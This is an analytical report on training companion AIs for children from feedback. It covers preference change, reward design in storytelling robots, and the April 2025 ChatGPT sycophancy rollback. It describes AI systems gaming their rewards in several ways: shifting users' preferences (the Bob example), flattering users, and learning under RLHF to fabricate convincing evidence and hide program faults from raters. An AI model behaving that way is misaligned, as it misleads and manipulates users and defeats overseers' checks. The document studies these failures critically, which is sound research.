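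When a child's taste changes, feedback that was correct when the child gave it goes out of date, and averaging in more of it makes the companion worse. The French robot's update rule forgets old feedback at a speed set by the learning rate α, but faster forgetting makes it more sensitive to mistaken feedback. The table shows this trade-off for an action that should get +1 but gets −1 one time in four.

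| Learning rate α | Presses until the old taste counts for half or less | Typical random swing in the learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

A companion AI should learn slowly from a child who contradicts herself and quickly from one whose preferences are changing. A four-year-old is likely to be doing both, so no single learning rate is best. A language model retrained once a year on pooled ratings falls even further behind children's changing preferences, since those who were four at one retraining are five by the next.

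### Going off what they passed over

Choosing may change what a child likes. In *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) had 30 four-year-olds rate stickers on a six-face scale, then formed sets of three that a child had rated the same. In one group, each child picked one of two stickers to take home, then chose between the sticker they had passed over and the third. Children took the third sticker 63.0% of the time. In the other group, the experimenter handed over the first sticker without offering a choice, and children then took the third 47.2% of the time. Egan, Santos and Bloom concluded that children liked a sticker less because they had passed it over.

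Holden (2008), in *Testing for Cognitive Dissonance*, objected that stickers with the same rating need not be equally attractive. If a child picks A over B, the possible rankings from best to worst are ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of the three, so children then offered B and C should pick C about 67% of the time even if their liking never changes. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, raised the same objection to decades of research on adults.

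Holden then repeated the experiment with 30 Norwegian four- and five-year-olds. In 79% of cases, they said they preferred one of two stickers they had just rated the same. They took the third sticker 51.9% of the time after a choice and 57.4% without one, so choosing had no apparent effect. But by his argument, the figure after a choice should have been 67%. He could only suggest that children pick somewhat arbitrarily when they like two stickers almost equally. When he used stickers they hadn't rated, which differed more in appeal, the figure was 68.2%.

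A blind choice avoids the objection because it can't reveal a taste. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, showed 96 four-year-olds three toys that differed only in colour, then hid two in one stocking and one in another. Half the children reached into the first stocking without looking and chose a toy. When they could then have a toy from either stocking, 66.7% avoided the one they had left behind. The other half had to take whichever toy the experimenter put on top, and only 35.4% of them avoided the one left behind. The expected figure after a blind choice is 50%, so the resemblance between 66.7% and Holden's 67% is a coincidence.

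*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* points out that the experiment's final choice was blind too, which makes it a poor measure of liking. The children may have stopped liking a stocking rather than a toy. The same review pooled four better-controlled studies of adults and estimated the effect at 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 that an earlier analysis found.

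Later experiments found the effect in younger children, but their results differ on when it begins. In *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age*, Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues (2022) gave 200 children aged 16 to 36 months a blind choice between two toys. From 26 months, children preferred a neutral toy to the one they had discarded, and the one they had chosen to the neutral toy, but younger children did not. However, *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (2020) reports the effect in preverbal infants, based on seven experiments with 189 infants. Most likely, choosing a thing does affect how much children like it by the age of three, but only a little.

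A small effect can still add up if a companion keeps reinforcing it. For example, a child with no preference between dinosaur and space stories could pick each night's story by drawing a token from a bag that starts with one token for each kind. After each draw, she returns the token and adds another of the same kind. One dinosaur story raises the chance that the next is also about dinosaurs from 1/2 to 2/3, and two raise it to 3/4. In the long run, two in five such children would choose one kind more than 80% of the time, and the first few draws would largely determine which. If the bag started with ten tokens of each kind, each choice would matter less, and almost none of the children would favor one kind that strongly.

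A companion that recommends whatever she chose last time would speed this up. It would then predict very well a taste that its early recommendations had created. A developer could check for this by randomising the first few recommendations and seeing whether children's later tastes follow them.

The snack study gives a reason to doubt that the effect lasts. Children who could choose freely settled on fewer kinds of snack by the third week, but their liking for the snacks tended to fall. The sticker and toy experiments measured choices made soon afterwards, so they can't show whether the effect would persist through weeks of repetition and boredom.

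### Which self should judge the companion?

Even if a developer could measure all these changes perfectly, the companion would still need a rule for what to do when a child wants different things at six and at twelve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that common training methods implicitly build in such a rule.

Carroll and colleagues write the reward as R with a subscript θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action can then get different scores from different versions of the same person. They call the problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every version the person could become.

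In the paper's example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates conspiracy content −100 at first and +100 once he is converted. If he rates the content each day and converts after the first, the ratings for three days add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him is the best policy for the total score. For a child, the content might be reminders about a badge for talking to her toy every day. She finds the reminders annoying at first, then starts to care about the badges and approves of each reminder from then on. Maximizing the total score exploits both Bob and the child, even though all their ratings are sincere.

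Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose judgement should count. The table applies each to a child.

| Whose judgement counts | Difficulty with a child |
|---|---|
| The child at each moment | The companion gains by making her easier to please |
| The final self, looking back | The companion may have shaped the adult who approves of it |
| The first self | It holds her to what she wanted at six |
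| The self she would have become without the companion | Nobody can observe that self, and it may have had bad habits too |
| The child at each moment, but the companion must not alter how her preferences develop | A tutor that can't awaken an interest is hardly a tutor |
| The child now, ignoring the future | The midnight story still wins |
| One self that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick |
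| Every self she could become, each of whom must do at least as well as without the companion | A single objecting self can rule out any action |

Carroll and colleagues show that a system judged by a person's first self can still cause change, even though it gains nothing by changing a judge who is fixed in the past. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his original ambition keeps him writing and miserable. A companion that took a six-year-old's wish to be a ballerina as its permanent goal could do the same to her at twelve.

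Judging an assistant by the preferences a user ends up with has the opposite fault, because it can reward the assistant for changing them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. For an assistant that maximises her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than continuing to encourage her, and Alice ends up content. They liken standard RLHF to this rule because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

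Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. It removes slow schemes like Bob's conversion, which yields reward only from the third step. But clickbait works in one step, and a system that plans only one step ahead can't account for the trust it loses later.

Treating one self's wishes, present or future, as the right ones is less strange for a child than for an adult, since parents and schools already overrule what children want now for the sake of what they may want later. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that the case for such paternalism depends partly on whether children choose rationally. Their snack test can't determine whose wishes should count, because it measures whether choices are consistent, not whether they are wise. A child who always demands the most juice would pass. When the researchers tried the test on economists, most took as much as they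 could of one snack, knowing that this would guarantee a perfect score.

Carroll and colleagues give counterexamples to eight rules but do not prove that every rule must fail. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. The eighth rule, their own proposal, is the most protective, but in several of their examples a system can satisfy it only by doing nothing. They suggest that in such cases developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

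## A storytelling robot that learned from preschoolers' faces and answers

A designer can base part of a companion's reward on what the child learns, so that the companion doesn't depend entirely on the child's wishes. Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* with Tega, a furry robot about 28 centimetres tall that told stories to children aged four to six. The children attended public schools around Boston and were bilingual or still learning English.

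Software analysed the children's faces, and the robot recorded their answers to its questions. Unlike the pupils who taught French by pressing buttons, these children gave no deliberate ratings. Each child met the robot once a week for six to eight sessions over three months. The robot told the child a story from a library of 81 picture books, showed the illustrations on a tablet, and then invited the child to retell the story.

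### How the robot scored a sentence

The robot used Q-learning and treated each sentence of a story as an action. There were six kinds of action, based on whether the sentence contained a word new to the child and whether its grammar was below, at or above her level.

The robot also sorted the child's behaviour into 20 states, which combined five kinds of response with four levels of facial arousal, a measure of how active her face was. She could leave a question unanswered, or give a short or long answer with or without prompting. The arousal levels were based on her own range in the first session, because some children are much more expressive than others.

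The reward was

reward = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × learning

The engagement score was 25n when the child answered a question and 25(n − 5) when she didn't, where n was her arousal level from 1 to 4. The learning score, based on her retelling, was −100 if she used no matching phrase and 0 if she used one with familiar words and grammar below her level. It was 50 if the phrase had either a new word or grammar at or above her level, and 100 if it had both.

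| Phrase and reaction | Engagement | Learning if she retells it | Reward if she retells it | Reward if she leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy phrase, top arousal, question answered | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Hard phrase, second arousal level, question answered | 50 | 100 | 75 | −25 |

If the child retells both phrases, the hard one earns a higher reward. If only engagement counted, the easy phrase would earn 100 and the hard one 50, so the same reactions would teach the robot to indulge the child with easy phrases. In this example, the easy phrase earns more whenever engagement makes up more than two-thirds of the reward. This is a prediction from Park and colleagues' formula, since they didn't test a robot rewarded only for engagement.

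The learning half also discourages stories that are too hard. If the child always retells the easy phrase and retells the hard one with probability q, the hard one earns 100q − 25 on average. It earns more than the easy phrase only if q is above 75%.

The robot also added every word a child used in a retelling to that child's list of known words. A phrase with a new word and challenging grammar could score 100 for learning once, but only 50 the next time. This made it harder for the robot to keep earning reward by repeating a success, the way the virtual dogs could by walking in circles. The engagement half of the reward had no similar adjustment for repetition, so a sentence that excited the child could earn full marks every time.

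### What the children learned

The researchers put 25 unfamiliar words, such as "donned" and "clamor", into four of the stories. They tested the children on these words before and after the study by asking them to pick the right picture out of four, so a child who only guessed would be wrong 75% of the time on average.

| Group | Children | Errors before | Errors after | Words right afterwards, out of 25 |
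|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with personalised stories | 22 | 74% | 51% | 12 |
| Robot with a fixed curriculum | 22 | 75% | 61% | 10 |
| No robot | 23 | 79% | 75% | 6 |

Two children in the fixed-curriculum group left before the end. The personalised group finished about two and a half words ahead of the fixed-curriculum group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). The fixed-curriculum group had more than half of the personalised group's advantage over children with no robot.

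Both robots told the four stories containing the test words, so the benefit of personalisation didn't come from giving children more of those words. The personalised robot could choose an easier or harder version of these stories, and in the other sessions it could choose any book.

We can't tell from the experiment how much the children's faces contributed, because the personalised robot also tracked each child's vocabulary and grammar, while the other followed a preset order. A robot that matched stories to a child's language level without responding to her face might have done just as well.

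### How little data one child provides

The robot had to learn 120 values for each child, one for every pairing of a state with an action. It collected about 423 observations per child, or about 3.5 per value. Park and colleagues report that the policies kept moving away from their starting point and had not settled after eight sessions.

If the reward for the same kind of sentence in the same state varies with a standard deviation of 50 points, the standard error of its average after 3.5 observations is about 27 points. That is more than the 25-point gap between the easy and hard phrases in the first table. Reducing the error to 10 points would take 25 observations of each pairing. At the study's rate of 59 observations per session, this would take about 51 weekly sessions, even if the observations were spread evenly across pairings. By then the child would be a year older, and some of the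 early data would be out of date. Akalin and Loutfi add that social signals tend to change gradually, which also affects how long a robot takes to learn from them.

Park and colleagues compared the children's policies and found that, on average, the best action for one child matched the best action for another only 21% of the time. They take this as strong evidence that the robot had personalised its behaviour. But two policies that each picked one of six actions at random would agree about 17% of the time, so noise could also explain most of the difference between the children's policies. The test for inconsistency, which trains two copies of a system on separate halves of one child's data, would help settle this.

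Park and colleagues suggest speeding up learning by sharing information between similar states, because children's engagement rarely jumped from one extreme to the other. A designer could also start every child with a policy learned from many children, but that policy would carry those children's shared biases.

### What faces reveal and miss

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes a method that converts facial reactions directly into rewards, without explicit feedback at any stage.

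In Park's study, children's faces were more active before questions they tried to answer than before questions they ignored. This supports using arousal as a sign of engagement, but the effect was very small across all the children (r = 0.095), though larger in the personalised group (r = 0.24). Arousal also doesn't distinguish positive from negative emotion, so a frightened child could score as highly as a delighted one.

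Even experts often disagree about which emotion a young child is showing. For *The Child Emotion Facial Expression Set*, two trained judges assessed 3,668 images and clips of children aged four to six and fully agreed on only 1,985. Judges were also less accurate with four-year-olds than with six-year-olds. Software may have particular trouble recognizing displeasure. In *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds*, a commercial program identified infants' positive expressions reasonably well but was close to chance at telling negative expressions from neutral ones. If the same holds for older children, a companion would detect when it had pleased a child but often miss when it had upset her.

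Body movement is just as ambiguous. Children with the personalised robot leaned forward more often, which Park and colleagues interpret as engagement. But they also leaned back more often, so they may just have moved more. Wrist sensors recorded higher skin conductance in these children, a sign of arousal, but the difference was already there during the greeting, when both robots behaved alike. The children may have been looking forward to the story, or the two groups may have differed from the start.

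Facial feedback can also become deliberate. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 museum visitors aged 6 to 72 press keys to train a computer player in a Mario game. They told some visitors that their facial expressions would also count, and those visitors exaggerated them, which made it easier to predict from a face whether the person was pressing the key for good or bad. A child who discovers that frowning changes the story could start frowning on purpose, which would make her feedback clearer but no longer spontaneous.

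Reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a museum, so the program didn't learn from them during the sessions. Li and colleagues tested learning from faces later, in a simulation. They also discarded data from 31 people because of problems such as covered faces, chewing gum and talking, and a child with a companion AI would be talking much of the time.

### Robots rewarded only for reactions

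An earlier Tega study comes closer to the missing engagement-only experiment. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills*, used the robot as a playmate in a tablet game that taught Spanish words to children aged three to five. After each task, the robot chose an emotional reaction, such as excitement, frustration or a yawn, or did nothing. Its reward came entirely from the child's face:

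reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

The software estimated how positive each child felt, a measure called valence, on a scale from −100 to 100. Between the first and last sessions, valence rose by 7 points among nine children whose robot learned from them and fell by 18 among nine whose robot did not. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers didn't compare how many words the two groups learned.

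The two parts of the reward could also change in opposite directions. When the robot yawned, valence rose but engagement fell. The reward weighted engagement three times as heavily as valence, so yawning increased the reward only if valence rose more than three times as much as engagement fell. The robot also never detected a lasting negative mood in any child, so it couldn't learn how to respond to one.

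The robot controlled only its own reactions, while an animated toucan on the tablet taught the Spanish words. The robot could therefore learn to indulge children by laughing more often, but not by making the lessons easier.

*Robofriend* (Glanz, Karpas and colleagues, 2023) describes a metre-tall robot teddy bear that reads to small groups of children. After each part of a story, it can praise the children, mildly scold them, ask a question, move its head and arms, or continue reading. Its reward increases when the children look at it and decreases when they move around or make noise. Wriggling, which Park and colleagues took as a good sign, would therefore lower this robot's reward.

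A more serious flaw is that the formula averages gaze only over the faces the camera can see. If two children look straight at the bear, scoring 1 each, and a third looks 60 degrees to the side, scoring 0.5, the average is 0.83. If the third child then walks away, the average rises to 1, while the totals for movement and probably noise fall. The bear counts the visible faces, but the count is not part of the reward. A policy that drove restless children away could therefore score better than one that engaged them.

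Besides the attention reward, the designers wrote rules that the bear must not ask two questions in a row or wave twice in a row, and that it must ask a question and wave at least once. The rules work by changing the reward, so the bear will probably follow them but might not. A teacher can also choose the bear's actions during its first sessions to give it examples to imitate.

Such rules prevent only the behaviour that designers write down. Glanz and colleagues say the bear should not try constant scolding, but none of the four rules they list forbids it. If scolding kept the children quiet and looking at the bear, the reward would favour it. The report gives no results with children, so we don't know what the bear would learn in practice.

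### Separating what pleases from what helps

A recent tutoring study gives a better idea of what happens when designers combine a quick reward with a measure of benefit. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) studied an online science tutor for middle and high schools. When a student got a question wrong, the tutor gave a hint or other help and let her try again. The researchers used records of randomly chosen help to compare policies with different goals on 178 biology questions.

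| Goal of the policy | Right on the second try | Estimated ability over the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| None (random help) | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Success on the second try | 67.2% | 0.250 |
| Ability | 60.6% | 0.332 |
| 40% second try, 60% ability | 63.7% | 0.332 |

The mixed reward kept the full gain in ability and about half of the extra success on the second try. The ability figures have margins of error of about 0.11 either way, so the exact differences are uncertain. Like pleasure, success on the second try is an immediate signal, and rewarding it can encourage the robot to give too much away.

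Improving students' ability was the more useful goal, but it was harder to measure. With at least 100 records for each kind of help, the researchers could detect differences in second-try success on 70.5% of questions, but differences in ability on only 11%. Students' ratings of their own confidence barely correlated with any of the other measures.

Schmucker and colleagues found almost no benefit from choosing different help for different students. The tutor they studied already matched question difficulty to each student's ability, which may explain the apparent conflict with Park's results. Personalisation may help mainly by getting the difficulty right, which doesn't require knowing what pleases each child.

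A randomised trial with 770 high-school students in Taipei supports this explanation. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught the students Python for five months and gave them all the same chatbot. For half of them, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem based on an estimate of how much they had mastered, which it made using a language model's analysis of their chats and their attempts at the problems. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, and the benefit was concentrated among beginners.

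The algorithm chose problems to increase mastery, yet engagement seems to have increased too. Students in both groups completed about the same number of problems, and a statistical analysis attributed almost all of the exam gain to extra time and attempts. Chung and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect, because they didn't randomly assign students' effort. Still, the result suggests that a system can hold students' attention without being rewarded for it.

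These methods depend on a test of what the child or student has learned, such as a vocabulary test or a Python exam. No such test exists for a companion AI that talks to a child about a quarrel with her friend, and a designer who can't measure whether the conversation helped may rely entirely on the child's reactions.

*ELLA* shows how to avoid that by leaving the main choices to adults. Parents picked four words for their child to learn and suggested themes she liked, and the researchers checked every story before the robot arrived. After each story, the robot asked a question such as whether the child had liked it, but her answer couldn't affect which story came next. This kept her passing wishes from changing the lesson, but the robot also couldn't drop a theme that had started to bore her.

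## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and what adult ratings teach

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, not a companion AI, and OpenAI's two accounts of the episode don't mention children. They do describe what can happen when a developer gives users' approval more influence over a language model.

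### The release and the rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

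OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Earlier that week, OpenAI had said in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes a test of the thumbs signal by itself, so how much it contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain.

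Simple arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs score the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If the thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the honest reply leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 1.5 = 1 − 2.5w

Suppose three changes each add 0.15 to w, starting from 0. Any one of them leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.63, and any two leave it ahead by 0.25. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.13.

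### Why the checks failed

The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, and it chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

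The A/B test was unlikely to expose a bias in the thumbs signal because the test relied on much the same feedback. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. A toy maker would have the same problem if it trained a toy on children's smiley-face ratings and then tested it with more smiley-face ratings.

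Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. In the shorter account, it also said it planned to give long-term user satisfaction more weight in training. That should help when users tire of flattery, but not when the flattery changes them. For example, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes an imagined user, Alice, who ends up satisfied after her assistant soothes her worries about her diet.

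### How ratings come to reward agreement

Agreement often deserves a good rating, because users are often right. But a reward model trained on many good replies that agree with the user may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in training data collected by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and then used those features to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors, but people also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

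A six-point shift turns an even split into 56 to 44. In the party example, that split was enough to raise the winning reply's odds about elevenfold when the penalty was loose.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that corrected the user with replies that persuasively agreed. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts.

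Optimising for such a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Claude 2's training went on, the model tailored its feedback more to what users said they liked and repeated their mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

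A newer analysis finds a weaker and less uniform preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three datasets of human choices, including the one from Anthropic. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreeing was appropriate.

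The datasets differed much more when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. Preferred replies leaned towards agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but against it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's raters are users judging replies to their own messages, while Anthropic's crowdworkers only pretended to be the user. The ordering fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that agreement bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. The datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

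### Convincing raters without being right

Ratings can also reward a model for making its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote computer programs. Paid adults judged output from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

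| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements made without a time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

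The models' accuracy barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the reading task, the trained model made up more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. In the programming task, its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

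This is closer to exploitation than to indulgence, because the models earned approval by giving raters false beliefs. The raters were not careless, since the 35 people in the reading task were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The tactics also worked on people who hadn't supplied any of the training data. These models misled raters in general, but a model that can tell its users apart may learn to manipulate only the susceptible ones.

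### How sycophantic models are in 2026

Newer models are still sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. Without any, the model agreed with users' stated opinions 72–80% of the time on three tests where a neutral model would score about 50%. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the model ended with the right answer on 59.6% of questions. An instruction to put accuracy first raised this to 81.9%, and one to put agreement first lowered it to 8.7%. The model did about equally well on neutral questions with or without these instructions, so they affected how easily it gave way to users rather than what it knew.

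Sycophancy doesn't seem to be rising or falling steadily. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three successive generations of Google's Gemini models.

Two other results matter more for a companion, which talks to the same child at length and may remember her. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight widely used models over five messages each. The models tended to give way or, when told to prioritise accuracy, to become cold and dismissive. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just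 before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. These results suggest that knowing more about a user can make a model more sycophantic, yet OpenAI had proposed more personalisation as part of its response to the April update.

### Whether people prefer flattery

People rate agreement above disapproval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 adults that compared AI replies endorsing a person's behaviour in a conflict with replies criticising it. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the AI. The endorsing replies also made them 10–28% less willing to make amends with the other person. A thumbs-up would therefore have rewarded advice that made reconciliation less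 likely.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than other participants to say their chosen assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

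More flattery doesn't always earn better ratings, though. In Naveed and Fain's study of 200 people discussing policy questions, the accuracy-first assistant got lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the others, but the two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary model. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that trust and perceived competence rose with moderate validation and then fell when the flattery became strong. When Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic than usual, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

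Together, these findings suggest that adults' approval rises as a model goes from critical to moderately agreeable, then levels off or falls. Training on approval would make an accurate but blunt model more agreeable, though not necessarily extremely so. The April update shows that a model can still become too agreeable, perhaps because the people in a short test don't have time to get tired of the agreement.

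Accurate answers may get lower ratings partly because they are blunt. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so we can't tell which change lowered the ratings. Claude 2's reward model also scored corrections much higher when they came with an explanation. A companion that says "Nearly, let's count again together" might therefore lose less approval than one that says "Wrong".

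Adults also seem to discount some of the flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. One explanation is that people expect the chatbot to take their side but still pay attention to the facts it gives. People who used AI less often converged less, which suggests that discounting flattery takes practice, and a six-year-old has had little of it.

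### How often adult raters agree

Bias aside, trained adults often disagree about which of two replies is better. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Its annotators matched the original label on 59% of pairs. An earlier dataset's makers reported 63% agreement between themselves and their annotators.

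These figures allow a rough comparison with the children who taught French to a robot. Suppose every pair has one truly better reply, and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two raters then agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 63% implies an e of about 0.25, and 59% implies about 0.29. The children got 26% of their grammar judgements wrong. So adults comparing chatbot replies may be about as noisy as eight-year-olds judging French determiners, although the adults' task is much less clear-cut.

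But not all disagreement is error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces much of the disagreement between raters to vague prompts, differences in taste, and disputes over when a model should refuse a request. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear instructions, but recording disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences. If half the children giving feedback like silly jokes and half don't, treating one half as mistaken would train a companion that suits only the other half.

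A developer can't easily solve the problem by dismissing a few bad raters either. In one of the datasets Ghafouri and colleagues studied, inconsistency varied continuously from person to person, with no separate group of unreliable raters.

Training can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), researchers added wrong labels. Below a 30% error rate, raising the rate by ten points lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. Training still helped at 45%, but at 50%, where the labels were completely random, it made the model worse than it was before training.

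### What cleaning the data removes

Developers can try to find and remove bad labels before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of doing this on four datasets. The method with the highest average reward score on all four used a committee of six publicly available reward models and removed a pair whenever most of them scored the rejected reply above the chosen one. Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. On a safety dataset, for example, removal raised the trained model's score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversal lowered it to 3.2. For methods that remove a fixed proportion of pairs, 20–30% worked best.

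Many of the removed pairs had poor prompts, such as a simple greeting or a vague question. Children's chats with a companion probably contain many messages like these, so the same method might discard much of what a young child says.

Cleaning by agreement works on random error because independent mistakes rarely coincide. It fails when raters share a bias, because they then agree on the biased answer. The table shows both cases for the child who says 7 + 5 is 13. In the middle column, each rater has a 25% chance of choosing "Brilliant!" by mistake. In the last column, the pleasure of hearing "Brilliant!" leads each rater to choose it 65% of the time, as in the earlier example with b = 2.

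| How the developer sets the label | Wrong labels with random error | Wrong labels with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 25% | 65% |
| Majority of five | 10% | 76% |
| Majority of nine | 5% | 83% |
| Three raters, keeping only unanimous pairs | 4% | 86% |

Every method that reduces the random error makes the shared bias worse. By discarding disagreements, the developer also removes the votes of the minority who preferred "Nearly, count again".

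Using reward models instead of people to clean the data doesn't avoid this problem if the models have learned the same bias. Yeh and Li couldn't know which labels were wrong, so they judged the methods using another reward model and GPT-4o. If both favored agreement, a method that preserved the bias could look successful.

### From adults' ratings to children's

The argument that children's ratings would make a companion sycophantic depends on several claims, and researchers have measured only some of them.

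| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training on ratings makes a model do more of what raters favour | Measured with adults' ratings |
| Adults sometimes rate agreement above a correct answer | Measured, but the size varies greatly between datasets |
| Children favour agreement at least as strongly | Assumed |
| Children miss more of a chatbot's mistakes than adults do | Assumed for chatbots, with some support from studies of robots and human speakers |
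| Children enjoy heavy flattery at least as much as adults do | Assumed |

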